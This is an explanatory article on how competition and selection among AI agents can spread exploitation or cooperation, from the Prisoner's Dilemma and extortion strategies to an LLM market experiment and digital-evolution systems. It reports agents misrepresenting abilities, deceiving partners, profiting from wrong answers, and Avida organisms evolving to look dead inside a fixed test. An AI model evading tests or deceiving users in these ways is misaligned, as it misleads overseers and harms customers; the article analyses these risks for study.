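# Ethical and safety implications of AI built on competition and selection among agents

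## What does it mean to model AI on competition among agents?

Competition among agents is both a way of building AI systems and a condition that many systems face once they are in use. In development, candidate programs attempt the same task or play against each other, and the developer keeps the ones that score best, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. After deployment, AI systems may compete for the same customers, contracts or attention, and the people who run them drop the losers and copy the winners. In both cases, the outcome depends heavily on what earns a good score. An agent can win by doing its job well, but it can also win by cheating its users, exploiting other agents or shifting burdens onto outsiders, and selection then spreads those behaviors.

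Most of the vocabulary for modeling AI on competition among agents comes from game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose, and the theory of natural selection, which deals with populations in which some members leave more copies of themselves than others.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent is a program or person that chooses actions and receives results that depend on them. A strategy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it could face, and a payoff is a number that measures how well the agent does. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example in game theory, needs only these three elements. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, tested the game on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous.

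The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor firearms offence. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and they replace the outcomes with numerical payoffs, commonly 5, 3, 1 and 0, where higher is better. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff of the agent whose moves label the rows.

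| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Defecting is therefore the better reply to either move, and an agent can work this out without guessing what the other will do or knowing what the other stands to gain. Game theorists say that defection "strictly dominates" cooperation.

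The other agent can reason in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own move. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An agent that switches from cooperation to defection gains 2 and reduces the other's payoff by 3 if the other cooperates, or gains 1 and reduces it by 4 if the other defects.

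This kind of situation, in which each agent gains by acting for itself but all do worse if all do so, is called a social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second example, in which Bill and Rose each own a cap but prefer the other's. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both would be happier if they swapped. The same problem arises in any market where one side could take the goods without paying, including markets where the buyers and sellers are programs.

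Calling an action "cooperation" does not mean it is good. The robbers who keep silent cooperate with each other in a way that harms everyone else, and when agents do this to people outside their group, it is usually called collusion. The argument for defection applies only to a single round, because agents that meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

The same payoff table can also describe agents that do not reason about their payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a theory in which payoffs affect how fast a strategy spreads. In the theory's best-known equation, the replicator dynamics, types that earn more than the population average grow as a share of the population. Defectors can therefore spread without understanding the dilemma, provided their higher payoffs produce more copies of them.

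### Selection without DNA or intention

When do extra points turn into extra copies? The standard answer comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in form or behaviour.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents, so that a parent's success carries over to them.
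- Differences in fitness: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

When all three conditions hold, the population changes, and this change is called selection. Fitness here means only how fast a type spreads relative to others, whether through copying, survival or imitation. It does not imply that the type is healthy, clever or good.

The conditions are very general. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and wrote that a population would evolve just the same if inheritance were cultural. The conditions do not even require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still become a larger share of the population.

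Selection and competition can each occur without the other. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competitive pressure can exist where no adaptation is possible. For example, two shops can compete while running the same unchanging chatbot. The cases that matter for safety mostly involve both, with agents gaining or losing at each other's expense and those gains determining which agents people or programs copy.

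In a population of AI agents, the trait that varies can be a piece of plain English. Most products that use a large language model give it a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the operator writes and the model receives before each user's question. Changing the prompt changes the behaviour, though the underlying model stays the same. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used this to build a very small evolving population. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, answered multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds.

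Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one market, an agent was fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one). An agent whose balance fell below zero was removed from the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

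All of Lewontin's conditions are present. Rewriting the prompts produces variation, each rewritten prompt keeps much of its parent's content (heredity), and bankruptcy and copying from the top five produce differences in fitness. The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote their prompts had no more information than they did.

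The populations diverged in the two markets. Where errors cost money, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. Where tokens cost money, average length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. An agent that writes 309 tokens and earns 100 loses 209 each round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that gave short answers survived, but short answers to hard multiplication are mostly wrong. By the end, prompts in this market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

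Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether the rewriting step alone could have produced these results by running a population in which they removed and copied agents at random. Its accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%, but the change varied too much across runs to be statistically significant. The model's rewriting habits may therefore have helped the first market a little, but they cannot explain the collapse in the second. The experiment does not establish that real markets work like this, because the researchers arranged for the three conditions to hold, used one model, and chose a task on which they already knew that brevity hurts accuracy. They also accept that bad agents are less likely to prosper where somebody checks the answers.

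### Three places where competition shapes AI

The arithmetic market models one setting, in which agents are already at work. Competition also occurs earlier, while developers are training a system, and at a larger scale, among the organisations that develop AI. These settings differ in what gets copied and who does the choosing.

The clearest case inside training is the evolutionary algorithm. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions to mathematical problems. It keeps a population of programs. A language model edits some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs the new programs and scores what they find. The system copies program code and selects it using a scoring rule that a person chose. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the same loop as the common pattern of such systems,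 and adds that their edits are deliberate, whereas those of older evolutionary algorithms were random. Deliberate edits make the process faster, but it still fits Lewontin's scheme, which does not require variation to be random.

Self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, is a looser fit because it need not involve a population from which losers disappear. It produced the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s and later AlphaGo, and researchers now apply it to language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains them on two-player language games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so that the opponent gets harder to beat as the learner improves. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) extends the idea to a model that detects false statements. In self-play, the rules of the game determine which adjustments to the agent's internal parameters persist.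 Hammond and colleagues compare this kind of step-by-step adjustment to the development of a single organism, although they also use the term "selection pressure" for it. Selection in Lewontin's sense occurs when a developer keeps a pool of versions and carries forward the strongest.

People usually copy a deployed agent's configuration, such as its prompt, its tools or a fine-tuned model (one that has had extra training for a particular use). Operators and customers choose which agents to keep using, and sometimes regulators do too, since they can ban a system. Agents may compete in markets, in bidding or for an audience's approval. Pilgrim and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results, and came to misrepresent their abilities. Batu El and James Zou found that models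 given extra training to win an audience's approval also behaved harmfully more often.

Organisations such as companies and governments copy designs and working practices from one another, and buyers, investors and military rivals decide which of them prosper. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest case for taking this seriously. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones, as Microsoft did when users left Internet Explorer for Chrome and it built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology. Even a developer who trains a new model from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, so designs can be passed on without copying a finished system. Hendrycks also expects firms to drop human checks that slow them down and to outcompete firms that keep them. This last claim is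 a forecast, and the browser example does little to support it, because those users were moving to the better product.

The three places affect one another. A supplier that charges by the token gives every operator a reason to favour terse prompts, and a laboratory that is losing customers can change the score its next model trains on. The places also differ in how much control people have. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, distinguishes two scenarios for AI that can itself undergo Darwinian evolution. In the "breeder" scenario humans set the criteria and control the copying, and in the "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from an open environment.

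### Harm that an agent plans and harm that spreads by copying

A harmful strategy is one that raises an agent's own fitness or payoff by imposing losses on users, other agents or outsiders. An agent that gives correct answers at a lower price doesn't meet this definition, because it gains from serving customers and its rivals' loss of business is a side effect. The silent calculator profited at the customer's expense by collecting 100 units for an answer that was wrong nine times in ten.

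Harm from an agent can be planned or selected. An agent plans harm when it represents the deceit or damage and acts as it does because of what that will bring. Harm is selected when it becomes common because its carriers get copied, whatever goes on inside them, as with the silent calculator, which nobody would say meant to cheat anyone. Selected harm is common in biology. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects, to argue that harming or manipulating another organism takes no superior intelligence. Hendrycks adds the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Biologists call such traits selfish because they spread their own carriers at others' expense. In this sense, "selfish" and "deceptive"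 describe what behaviour does and imply no conscious motive.

Experiments could in principle distinguish harm that an agent plans from harm that selection spreads. If an agent no longer knows what it stands to gain, it should stop causing the harm it planned for that gain. Pilgrim and colleagues built their market without giving agents this knowledge, and accuracy still collapsed. If the payment rule changes or the copying stops, selected harm should stop spreading, though agents that already behave harmfully will continue to do so.

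Planned and unplanned harm call for different remedies. A safety team that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of a scheme may catch planned harm, but it would find no scheme in an agent that only calculates and writes out no reasoning. Removing that agent would not help much either if its replacement is a copy of another equally profitable agent.

Deception that combines planning and selection is likely, and perhaps more worrying than deception from either alone. The bidding agents revised their instructions based on what had won contracts, which looks closer to planning, but an operator who then copied the most successful bidder would spread the deceit by selection. Deception can also arise from ordinary training, with no population involved. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that the origin matters less than the effect, because deception from either source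 gives an AI system leverage over people. That seems right about the danger, but the origin still seems to matter for the cure, since preventing the deception requires knowing whether to change the agent, the training or the market.

The silent calculator raises three questions about competition in general. Does competition among agents produce harmful strategies, and if so, under which rules? Can people design agents, or the rules they interact under, so that mutually beneficial behaviour succeeds and lasts? Is the danger new, or have firms and states always posed it when they compete and copy whatever wins?

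## When does competition reward exploitation, and when does it reward cooperation?

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma show which move pays better in a single meeting. They do not show which behaviour takes over a population, because there an agent's payoff depends on whom it meets, and the mix of agents keeps changing as the successful ones multiply. The replicator dynamics describe that change. For each type of agent *i*:

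rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the type's share of the population, *w*ᵢ is its average payoff, and *w̄* is the average payoff of the whole population. The change in the type's share is proportional to both *w*ᵢ − *w̄* and *x*ᵢ, which appears because agents can copy a type only if it already has members.

### One generation by hand

Suppose that 90% of a large population cooperate, 10% defect, and each agent plays one round with a random partner for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

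- A cooperator earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 on average.
- A defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.
- The population as a whole earns 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89.

If the population reproduces in separate generations, a type's new share is its old share times its payoff, divided by the population's average payoff. The cooperators' new share is 0.9 × 2.7 ÷ 2.89, or about 84%. Repeating the calculation gives 75%, then 63%, then 48%. By the eighth generation, less than 1% of the population cooperates.

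The defectors do not end up well off either. Their average payoff falls from 4.6 towards 1 because they run out of cooperators to exploit. Nowak (2006) points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that selection in this game steadily lowers the population's average fitness.

The calculation assumes that copies are exact, that agents are copied in proportion to their payoffs, and that the population is large enough for luck to average out. Relaxing these assumptions mostly changes how fast cooperators decline. For example, if payoffs have only a small effect on who gets copied, cooperators still disappear, but more slowly. The calculation also assumes that partners meet at random and never meet again, and these two assumptions matter far more.

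The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a test for where such a process can come to rest. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, give the formal version. Write E(A, B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

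- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that I does better against itself than J does against it; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the two tie against I, but I does better against J than J does against itself.

In the one-round game, defection passes the stability test and cooperation fails it, because defecting is the better reply to either move. Passing means only that a strategy can resist being replaced by another, so a stable strategy may still be bad for everyone who uses it, as defection is here.

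### Ten rounds instead of one

Now each pair plays ten rounds, and agents that play Tit for Tat replace the cooperators. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Two Tit for Tat agents cooperate throughout and earn 3 × 10 = 30 each. Against an agent that always defects, Tit for Tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while the defector gets 5 + 9 = 14. Two defectors earn 10 each.

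| Total payoff over ten rounds | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always Defect** | 14 | 10 |

If *p* is the share of the population that plays Tit for Tat, a Tit for Tat agent earns 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 21*p* on average, and a defector earns 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 4*p*. Tit for Tat is ahead when 9 + 21*p* > 10 + 4*p*, or when *p* is more than 1/17 (about 6%). If Tit for Tat starts above that share, it spreads through the whole population, and if it starts below, defection does. Each strategy is stable against the other, so the same rules can produce a population of cooperators or defectors depending on the starting mix.

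Tit for Tat may not need to reach 6% of the population if its users tend to meet each other. In a population of almost entirely defectors, who earn 10 per match with one another, a Tit for Tat agent that meets its own kind in a fraction *q* of its matches earns 9 + 21*q* per match on average. It breaks even when one match in 21 is with its own kind, however rare that kind is overall. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, describes a mathematical analysis that reaches the same conclusion, that a small cluster of reciprocators is enough to start cooperation among egoists.

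The calculation also considers only two strategies, which makes Tit for Tat look stronger than it is. An agent that plays Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 27 + 5 = 32 against Tit for Tat, more than the 30 that Tit for Tat earns against itself. Once that strategy is common, agents do better by defecting in the ninth round as well, then in the eighth, and so on back to the first. Cooperation therefore requires that agents not know when the game will end, because, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) states, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when they know the number of rounds.

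An agent that always cooperates causes a slower problem. It earns 30 against Tit for Tat, the same as Tit for Tat earns against itself, so neither condition for stability keeps it out. Such agents can become more common by chance, and if there are enough of them, defectors will again have agents to exploit.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod asked people to submit computer programs for the repeated game, to see how strategies fare against opponents designed to do well. The first tournament drew 14 entries. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, always for the same number of rounds, and Axelrod ranked them by average payoff. Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest program, Tit for Tat, and it won.

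The second tournament was open to the public, including readers of computer hobbyist magazines, and drew 62 entries by Axelrod's count. Each pair played five matches of different lengths. Entrants did not know the lengths, so they could not plan a last-round defection. Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod attributed this to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation once the other side does, it does not try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple.

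Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won both tournaments by drawing many matches at high scores.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run on modern machines and played the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat came first in about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which resembles Tit for Tat but adds a routine for ending cycles of retaliation, came first in about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so with different luck Borufsen's program might have won and become the textbook example.

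The choice of opponents is a bigger reason than luck to be cautious about the tournament results. Knight and colleagues found that the original field especially favoured Tit for Tat. The top 15 programs all cooperated in at least 80% of their moves, so a strategy that cooperated with cooperators had plenty of good partners. When the researchers added newer strategies or random errors, several little-noticed entries did well. The tournaments showed that a program can do very well without exploiting anyone, but they did not establish that Tit for Tat is the best strategy in general, and there is probably no such strategy.

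### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for Tat copes badly with errors. If two Tit for Tat agents are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, where each scores 1 point a round. In a long enough match with random errors, however rare, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves and averages 2.25 points, the same as if both agents chose their moves by coin toss.

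Generous Tit for Tat, one of two repairs to Tit for Tat that Nowak reviews, cooperates after its partner cooperates and sometimes after its partner defects. If cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner a benefit *b*, the strategy forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*. When the benefit is three times the cost, it forgives two defections in three on average.

Win-stay, lose-shift, which some papers call Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and changes it otherwise. If one of two such agents defects by accident, it gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the error. The strategy also exploits agents that cooperate unconditionally: if it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. This exploitation prevents the drift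 towards unconditional cooperators that undermines Tit for Tat.

Against a player that always defects, though, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round and loses each of those rounds. Nowak therefore sees Tit for Tat as good for starting cooperation among defectors and win-stay, lose-shift as better for maintaining it.

### Nowak's five mechanisms

Repeated meetings are one of five mechanisms Nowak describes that let cooperation evolve. He derives a condition for each from a simplified game in which a cooperator gives up *c* so that another agent gains *b*, while a defector gives up nothing and provides no benefit.

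| Mechanism | How it works | Cooperation can evolve if |
|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | Agents help relatives; *r* is the probability that helper and helped share a gene | *r* > *c*/*b* |
| **Direct reciprocity** | The same two agents meet repeatedly; *w* is the probability of another meeting | *w* > *c*/*b* |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | Agents help those with a good reputation; *q* is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation | *q* > *c*/*b* |
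| **Network reciprocity** | Agents deal only with their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters; *k* is the average number of neighbours | *b*/*c* > *k* |
| **Group selection** | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster; *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* |

If cooperating gives the recipient a benefit three times the cost to the cooperator, cooperation can evolve between full siblings, who share a gene with probability 1/2, but not between cousins, who share one with probability 1/8. Between strangers, it requires a greater than one in three chance that they will meet again or that they know each other's reputation. On a network, agents must have fewer than three neighbours on average. In a population divided into groups, the maximum group size must be less than twice the number of groups.

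Suppose each round leads to another with probability *w*. A match then lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, and two Tit for Tat agents earn an average of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. A defector who meets Tit for Tat gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Defecting therefore earns less if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which rearranges to *w* > *c*/*b*, the rule for direct reciprocity.

When any of three of the five conditions holds, those for kin, networks and groups, cooperators do better than defectors at any share of the population. The two rules for reciprocity ensure only that cooperation survives once it is common, so reciprocators must still pass a threshold like the 1/17 above. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, found that direct and indirect reciprocity have identical payoff tables, and so count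 four distinct mechanisms instead of five. The group rule also depends on the simplifying assumptions that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and that groups rarely split.

Nowak leaves punishment off his list of mechanisms. He accepts that it can raise the level of cooperation, but argues that it isn't a mechanism in its own right, because the evolutionary models of punishment until then all relied on reputation, networks or groups to get punishment started.

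Software fits some of these conditions unusually well. Two copies of one program have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, higher than that of ordinary siblings, so a tendency to help copies could spread whenever it benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper.

### Strategies that extort

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force an unfair split on an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists had generally assumed that no such strategy existed.

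Their extortioner remembers only the previous round. In one of their examples it cooperates with the following probabilities:

- 11/13 if both agents cooperated last time
- 1/2 if it cooperated and the opponent defected
- 7/26 if it defected and the opponent cooperated
- 0 if both defected

In a long match, these four numbers guarantee that the extortioner's average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as the opponent's does, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11, and the two average 3.73 and 1.91 per round respectively. If the opponent always defects, they soon settle into mutual defection and get 1 each per round.

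In the proof, each agent's long-run score is a ratio of determinants, which are single numbers computed from square grids of numbers. One column of the grid depends only on the extortioner's probabilities. The extortioner can choose these so that the column equals another column, which holds a chosen combination of both agents' payoffs. Two equal columns make the determinant zero, so the two scores have a fixed linear relation whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson therefore called this family "zero-determinant" strategies. Another strategy in the family fixes the opponent's score at any chosen value between 1 and 3.

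The extortioner's opponent can raise its own score only by cooperating more, and each point it gains brings the extortioner three. Press and Dyson simulated a harsher extortioner, which took five times the opponent's surplus. The opponent made small changes that improved its own score, and in every run it ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 points a round against the extortioner's 3.94. An AI agent that learned only by improving its own score against a fixed opponent could be exploited in much the same way.

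An opponent that understands what is going on can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will ask for less. The game then becomes an ultimatum, and the outcome depends on who can hold out longer. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer adjusts it, a case Press and Dyson describe, refusal achieves nothing.

People do not always resist extortion by a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), human subjects played against computer programs. When the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This may be because there is little point in punishing a program that will not learn. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023)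 argues for "unbending" strategies, which can foster fairness by not giving in.

### Why extortion fails in a large population

An extortioner that beats every opponent can still die out, because a successful strategy soon has to play against copies of itself. Adami and Hintze tested a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to an average of 2 points. It earns about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it wins every match. But it also holds its own copies to 2 points, while win-stay, lose-shift agents earn 3 from one another. Under replicator dynamics, the zero-determinant strategy went extinct from every starting share they tried, including 90% of the population. Simulations with 1,024 individual agents gave nearly the same result.

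Extortioners do even worse against each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so two of them end up defecting permanently and get 1 point each. An agent that gives in to a three-to-one extortioner gets 1.91. Extortion is not evolutionarily stable, because a newcomer that cooperates does better against extortioners than they do against each other.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that another group of zero-determinant strategies, which they called generous, takes over instead. An extortioner makes sure it gets the larger share of any gain above mutual defection, whereas a generous agent accepts the larger share of any loss below mutual cooperation. If the generous agent falls one point short of the payoff for mutual cooperation, its opponent falls short by only χ points, where χ is a number between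 0 and 1 that the generous agent sets.

An agent that is too generous can be exploited and displaced. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer has more than a 1 in *N* chance of replacing it in a population of *N*, which is the chance a newcomer would have if its strategy made no difference to payoffs. If payoffs only weakly influence which strategies agents copy, a generous strategy is robust when χ is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1). In a population of 100, this means a defector must lose at least about 0.51 points for every point the generous agent loses.

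In one set of simulations, populations of 100 moved from extortion to generosity. When mutation could produce any strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent over a hundred times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. In very small populations, however, extortioners were abundant and generous agents were almost absent.

### What tips the balance

Population size affects whether an agent gains more by earning a high payoff or by outscoring its opponent. The coercive strategy that earns 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift and allows it 2 is ahead in a population of two. If a second win-stay, lose-shift agent joins, the two of them also earn 3 from each other, which raises their average to 2.5 and puts them ahead of the coercer. A prize for relative success can make outscoring a partner worthwhile even in a large population. *Extortion strategies resist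 disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that people find it hard to discipline an extortioner who earns a bonus for outdoing its partner. Leaderboards and winner-takes-all contracts also reward relative success, so a developer who selects agents by rank may be creating conditions that favor extortion.

Repetition favours cooperation in a more straightforward way. In matches of *n* rounds, Tit for Tat must make up more than 1/(2*n* − 3) of the population to get ahead of Always Defect. With two rounds this is impossible. With three it needs more than a third of the population, and with a hundred it needs about 0.5 per cent. These figures assume that an agent knows it is facing the same partner. A program that can change its name after every deal is always playing a first round, in which Tit for Tat cooperates and can be exploited.

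Recognition can also help the exploiters. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive agents a tag that let them cooperate with one another and coerce everyone else. Tagged coercers drove out unconditional defectors once they made up more than 20% of the population. When the defectors could also recognise their own kind and cooperate among themselves, the coercers had to make up more than 69%. Other agents can gain by forging tags, so Adami and Hintze expected any such advantage to be short-lived.

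Agents can't easily tell an accident from an attack when there is noise, so they must choose between needless feuds and being exploited. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found the same weakness in strategies written by language models. A 10% error rate made aggressive agents more likely to take over in every evenly mixed population.

Whether competition rewards exploitation may depend most on whether the harmed party can retaliate. In a population of agents that always cooperate, the three-to-one extortioner no longer dies out. It earns 3.73 from each of them while they earn 3 from one another, so it spreads until it makes up 4/9 of the population, when its encounters with other extortioners cancel the advantage. Retaliation also has to reach the agent that caused the harm. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, found that deception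 by language-model agents backfired when a partner could refuse to cooperate with the deceiver, but benefited the deceiver when the whole group shared the benefits and nobody could exclude it.

Many of the people AI agents could harm cannot easily retaliate. A customer who cannot tell wrong answers from right ones will keep paying an agent that gives wrong ones. Fines or contracts may supply the missing penalty, but somebody has to detect the harm first. Hendrycks doubts that mechanisms like Nowak's would protect humans from AI systems at all. People outside the game have even less leverage, since they make no moves and an agent loses nothing by harming them. For example, two pricing programs that play Tit for Tat can keep prices high for years, which harms customers but counts as cooperation by every measure in this theory.

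## What did earlier programs and robots evolve when they competed?

Researchers were breeding competing programs and robots decades before language models existed, and several of their experiments produced the kinds of exploitation that the theory predicts. Most of this work belongs to digital evolution, which studies populations of programs copied with random changes. The programs were tiny by today's standards, and some had fewer than a hundred instructions. That is far too few to represent a plan, so any harmful behavior in those programs spread through selection alone.

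### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to see whether programs that only copied themselves would evolve into something more varied. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single program 80 instructions long. Programs take turns running for small slices of processor time. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though it deletes programs that generate errors sooner. Random changes alter both stored code and new copies. Ray didn't score the programs, so a program spreads only by copying itself faster than the reaper deletes it.

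Programs in Tierra can read and run each other's code but cannot overwrite it.

The original program copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the marker patterns at its beginning and end, and subtracts their positions to get its own length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which it locates by searching for another marker, and the routine copies the program one instruction at a time.
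4. It releases the copy, which then runs as a separate program.

Changing a single bit in one instruction makes the marker for the copying routine look like the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring have no copying routine. They cannot reproduce alone, but when one calls the missing routine, the search for it continues into neighbouring memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If an intact program lies within that range, the short program uses that program's routine to copy itself. Ray called these short programs parasites, and they typically appeared early in a run.

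The host loses nothing directly, but it now has a competitor that has to copy little more than half as much code. Parasites cannot take over, because they need hosts nearby. When hosts are scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors make the reaper kill them sooner, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall like those of predators and prey.

Some programs then evolved resistance to parasites. Ray put one parasite between two programs of a resistant 79-instruction type, and the parasite reproduced a little before dying out. Populations of this type kept parasites out for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Ray tested 15 parasites of that length, and only this one succeeded.

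Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites in turn. When a parasite calls the copying routine of one of these "hyperparasites", the routine continues into the hyperparasite's reproduction cycle instead of returning control to the parasite. That cycle replaces the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyperparasite's own, so from then on the processor copies the hyperparasite.

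Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Cooperation then evolved, as expected from the rule for kin selection. The cooperating programs were 61 instructions long and could reproduce only beside one another, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheating programs, 27 instructions long, then settled between the neighbours and captured control as it passed.

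Ray designed none of these interactions, but his settings made them possible. This kind of parasite could exist only because programs could run each other's code. The communities whose ecology he studied in detail also ran under settings that favoured short programs, and a program can quickly become shorter by losing its copying routine. But parasites might still have evolved in another form under different rules. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites seem inevitable in evolving systems of replicators and emerge readily in both models and laboratory experiments.

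The parasites also benefited the population as a whole. When Ray ran 20 sizes of host together without mutation, only the eight smallest survived. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because he feared that code evolving on real machines could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts Tierra as an example of evolution without human selection, but disputes that current AI development is close to it.

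### Evading a test in Avida

Avida is a later system of self-copying programs, which its users call organisms. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks run faster and so replicate faster. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop organisms in Avida from evolving to replicate faster, so that he could study how they coped with high mutation rates. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

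Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead in the test but replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, so organisms could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some tasks sped up replication, and the organisms now performed these only some of the time. An organism that performs such a task half the time has an even chance of replicating slowly during the test, and it can still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. As the experiment ran, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have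 out-replicated its ancestors.

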